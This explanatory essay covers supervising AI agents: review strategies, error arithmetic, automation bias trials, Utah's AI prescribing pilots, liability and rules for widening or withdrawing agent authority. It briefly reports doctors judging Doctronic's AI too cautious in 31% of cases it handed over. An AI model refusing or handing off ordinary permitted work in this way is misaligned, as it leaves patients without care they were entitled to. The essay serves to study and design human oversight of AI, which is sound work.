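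The same hold would be dangerous for an alert that a patient's potassium has reached a life-threatening level. The patient's heart could stop during an hour's delay, whereas a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a doctor's time. The agent should send the alert at once, even though it can't be unsent, and leave any change of medication to the doctor. In an emergency, holding every irreversible action for approval can itself cause irreversible harm.

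## Human review and the gradual widening of an agent's authority

Holding an agent's message for human review helps only if the reviewer notices the mistake. Hospitals, banks and public offices that lack good automatic tests depend heavily on reviewers, but few know how many errors their reviewers catch. In experiments, people who check an AI's work often accept its mistakes.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

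Suppose a housing office uses an agent to decide applications for rent subsidies. A caseworker could approve every decision before it takes effect, or review a random sample afterwards. The agent could also decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a caseworker. Or a caseworker could watch the agent at work and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

If a caseworker approves every decision, they have a chance to stop any error, but this takes the most time. Reviewing a random 5% of decisions leaves most errors in place, though it gives the office a fair estimate of how many there are. Having the agent pass doubtful cases to a caseworker saves time if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Watching the agent work suits long tasks with visible steps, such as an hour's work on a 200-page file, but is too slow to stop a refusal letter that goes out in a second.

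As programmers gain experience with an agent, they tend to move from approving its actions to watching it work. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action if they can step in when it matters. This is reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually restore. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so the person watching has to know the work well.

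### Reading everything or only the doubtful cases

Suppose the housing office's agent makes 2,000 decisions a month and gets 40 wrong, and the caseworkers have 100 hours for review. If they read all the decisions, they have three minutes for each. At that speed they catch 24 of the errors (60%) and miss 16.

They could instead spend 15 minutes on each of the 400 decisions about which the agent is least confident. If this fifth holds 70% of the errors, or 28, and the caseworkers catch 90% of those, about 3 slip past them. Another 12 are in the decisions that nobody read, so about 15 remain. In general,

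errors left = all errors × (1 − share of errors in the cases read × share of those caught).

| Cases read | Share of errors in them | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 100% | 60% | 16 |
| Least confident 400, if confidence is a good guide | 70% | 90% | 15 |
| Least confident 400, if confidence is unrelated to errors | 20% | 90% | 33 |
| Least confident 400, if the agent is surest when it is wrong | 5% | 90% | 38 |

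With these catch rates, reading the doubtful fifth catches more errors than reading everything only if that fifth holds more than two-thirds of the errors. The office can't take this for granted, since the most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard separated its successes from its failures little better than chance. To check, caseworkers could also read 400 random decisions from the other 1,600. They should find about 3 errors if confidence predicts errors well, and about 8 if it is unrelated to them.

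Reviewers are likely to catch a larger share of the errors among the 400 doubtful decisions, because they have more time per case and because errors are more common there. One in 14 of these decisions is wrong, compared with one in 50 overall, and people find rare errors harder to spot. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A model that makes fewer errors could therefore make the remaining ones harder for people to catch.

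### When reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), older research in aviation, medicine and the military attributed it mainly to limited attention, and a language model's fluent explanations may make its advice seem more credible.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model-Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among Physicians Trained in AI Literacy* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received only sound suggestions, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, although the doctors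 were free to ignore the suggestions. The trial was small, but it suggests that a training course won't solve the problem of doctors relying on faulty suggestions.

People accept biased advice about job applicants too. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favored one group, participants favored the same group in up to 90% of cases. A recruiter who approves an agent's shortlist may therefore pass on its bias.

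Two studies of pathologists, who examine tissue for disease, seem to conflict on how common the problem is. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across an important threshold of 25%, correcting 29 assessments and making 38 wrong. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the estimates less accurate.

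*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, and readers adopted its error in 12 of those 120 (10%). A hospital comparing such studies should look at how often readers correct the AI when it is wrong, because the overall rate at which accuracy falls mostly reflects how often the AI is right.

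On balance, AI advice often helps doctors, but it can also mislead them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes several randomized trials in which doctors working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. In another experiment, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

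Reviewers may also check less when they believe the agent is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this, apparently with language models as reviewers. The drafts had an error rate of 30%. When the reviewers were told this rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it.

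If people behave similarly, an office can learn a lot from how often its reviewers open the source documents. Planting errors is a more direct way to measure what share of mistakes reviewers catch, although *Counting the Bandages* warns that it can make reviewers look better than they are. Where time allows, reviewers should write down their own decision before they see the agent's.

### More work than people can read

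In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had asked them to double their output with AI. Total code changes grew to about three times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many changes to review. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

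The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. Perhaps many of the earlier reviews had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers did a good job. But He and colleagues point out that the reversal rate misses many defects, including ones that only make the code harder to maintain. They recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and tracking the changes nobody reads.

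A law firm has even less evidence, because it has no reversal rate for contracts. If its agent triples the number of drafts and the partners read faster to keep up, the firm's records may still show that a partner approved every contract.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is running the clearest public test of widening an AI's authority in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency responsible for a state rule can together relax that rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions.

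The first prescribing pilot, run by Doctronic, covers renewals of about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks for a more recent prescription, and the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

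A second pilot, by Legion Health, covers only psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The third, by Nolla Health, treats acne in adults and goes further because its AI can issue a first prescription. The AI examines photographs of the face and the patient's answers, then chooses from a fixed list of creams and other skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the starting price as $4.99 a month.

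| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% every month | Random sample every month | Sample every week |

Legion's AI must agree with the doctors in more than 98% of cases in the first stage and more than 99% in the second. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes somewhat different stages for pilots like Nolla's. The first requires two doctors to approve each prescription, and the last requires review of a monthly sample of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, the AI needs at least 95% agreement and must not have missed any "hard stop", such as a pregnancy,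 that requires it to refuse the case or hand it over.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarizes the results Doctronic published for its first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors considered the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on for medical reasons.

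The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed it, so the state has started an independent review. The 97% figure also uses a lenient standard, counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepted it. An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between AI and doctors as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

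Nolla's pilot is only about two months old. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes the company's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's earlier recommendations.

Doctors have objected both to the plan and to how it was agreed. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for Doctronic's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend Doctronic because a doctor was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board and the state's AI office have since set up a joint working group.

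The American College of Physicians objects to the later stages, in which the AI would act without a doctor's prior approval. It argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe. The second point is especially strong if the doctors see the AI's recommendation before they decide, since automation bias would raise the agreement rate.

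The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

### What a clean record can show

As with the accounts department's payments, a clean record gives only an upper limit on the true error rate, about 3/n after n cases at 95% confidence. If the doctors catch every error, the limit is about 3% after Nolla's first 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. If they catch only 60% of errors, the limit after 500 patients with a clean record is about 1%.

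For a poorly chosen acne cream, that may be good enough. But suppose a system causes severe harm in one of every 10,000 prescriptions. The first 500 cases have only a 5% chance of including at least one instance, and the company would need about 30,000 cases without severe harm to show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. Some harm also appears months later, after the doctor has marked the case as correct.

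The mix of cases also matters. Doctronic's list includes allergy tablets and blood thinners, and 250 correct renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that it will renew blood thinners correctly. Utah has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can move to the next stage. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

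Evidence about rare harm has to come from other sources. Testers can invent difficult patients, such as one who mentions a pregnancy only in passing. Pharmacists and patients can report problems, and the state could compare hospital admissions among the AI's patients with admissions among similar people. Limiting what the AI can prescribe is probably even more effective. For example, Nolla's AI can't order isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, even if it misjudges a patient.

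### Who answers for an agent's error

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is an early case about a chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company would probably find it even harder to deny responsibility for an agent it had authorized to issue refunds.

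Professionals also remain responsible for what they sign. In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, so judges fine lawyers who cite invented cases in their filings. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. Doctors must provide the care that a competent colleague would, so following bad AI advice can be negligent, and ignoring good advice may become negligent as the tools improve.

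In Utah, a doctor's name stays on every prescription, even at the stage where no doctor reads it first. Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its doctors are liable for problems its AI causes, according to a pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026). Patients can still sue, but the state has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI handled.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A doctor whose name is on thousands of prescriptions they haven't read is close to being one. An organization that makes someone responsible for an agent should give that person enough time to check the agent's work and the power to stop it.

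Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, from December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organizations that use them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires a person to approve every decision, or sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Qazi and colleagues' trial suggests that being aware of automation bias won't be enough to prevent it.

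Insurers have responded in different ways. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and company directors. Armilla, by contrast, began selling insurance in 2025 that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy needs a measured baseline, so a firm that has tested its agent has an advantage.

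Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, which leaves the insurer and the policyholder to argue about coverage after a loss. Utah requires companies in its clinical pilots to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or to insure themselves, before they enroll a patient. A hospital or law firm elsewhere should get a written answer from its insurer about coverage before it lets an agent act alone.

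### When to widen an agent's authority, and when to take it back

*Counting the Bandages* offers a rule for deciding when review can stop. First find the error rate below which review costs more than it saves, then collect about 3 divided by that rate in clean audits. Suppose the housing office pays $5 to review a decision, a missed error costs $1,000, and reviewers catch 90% of errors. The acceptable error rate is

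5 ÷ (0.9 × 1,000) ≈ 0.56%

so the office needs about 540 thorough audits without an error. If a missed error costs $100,000, it needs about 54,000. For most offices this means that people will keep reviewing the most serious decisions, at least until better checks or a way to limit the harm are available.

The office should write its rules down before the agent starts, when nobody yet depends on the time it saves:

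| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| 540 thorough audits of one type of case find no errors | The agent decides that type alone, and a caseworker reads a random 5% |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | Each reviewer gets fewer cases, and the agent gets no new powers |
| Errors in the sample exceed the agreed limit, or the subsidy rules change | Caseworkers approve that type of case in advance again |
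| The model, tools or instructions change | The office retests the agent on stored cases, then approves the first 100 live decisions in advance |
| The agent causes serious harm, misses a required handover or exceeds its permissions | The agent stops, and caseworkers look for other families affected |

Authority should grow by type of case, as it now does for Doctronic's medications. Handling renewals for pensioners well is not evidence that an agent can assess a self-employed builder's income. Utah also withdraws authority after a severe adverse event or critical failure. The company must inform the state within 24 hours, and doctors must approve every prescription again.

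A model update is easy to overlook because the agent looks the same afterwards, so the office's contract should require notice before the provider changes the model. The new version should meet the same minimum scores for consistency and safety that the Princeton group, in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, recommends setting before an agent goes into use. Smaller adjustments matter too. Doctors called some of the Doctronic AI's handovers too cautious, and the company says it can tune the AI to approve more renewals. That may be sensible, but the 91% agreement rate applies to the AI before any such change.

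Taking authority back also requires people who can still do the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centers adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so something else may have caused the drop. Still, the housing office should have caseworkers decide some applications without the agent every month. This keeps them in practice, and if an expert checks those decisions too, the office can find out whether the agent makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers.
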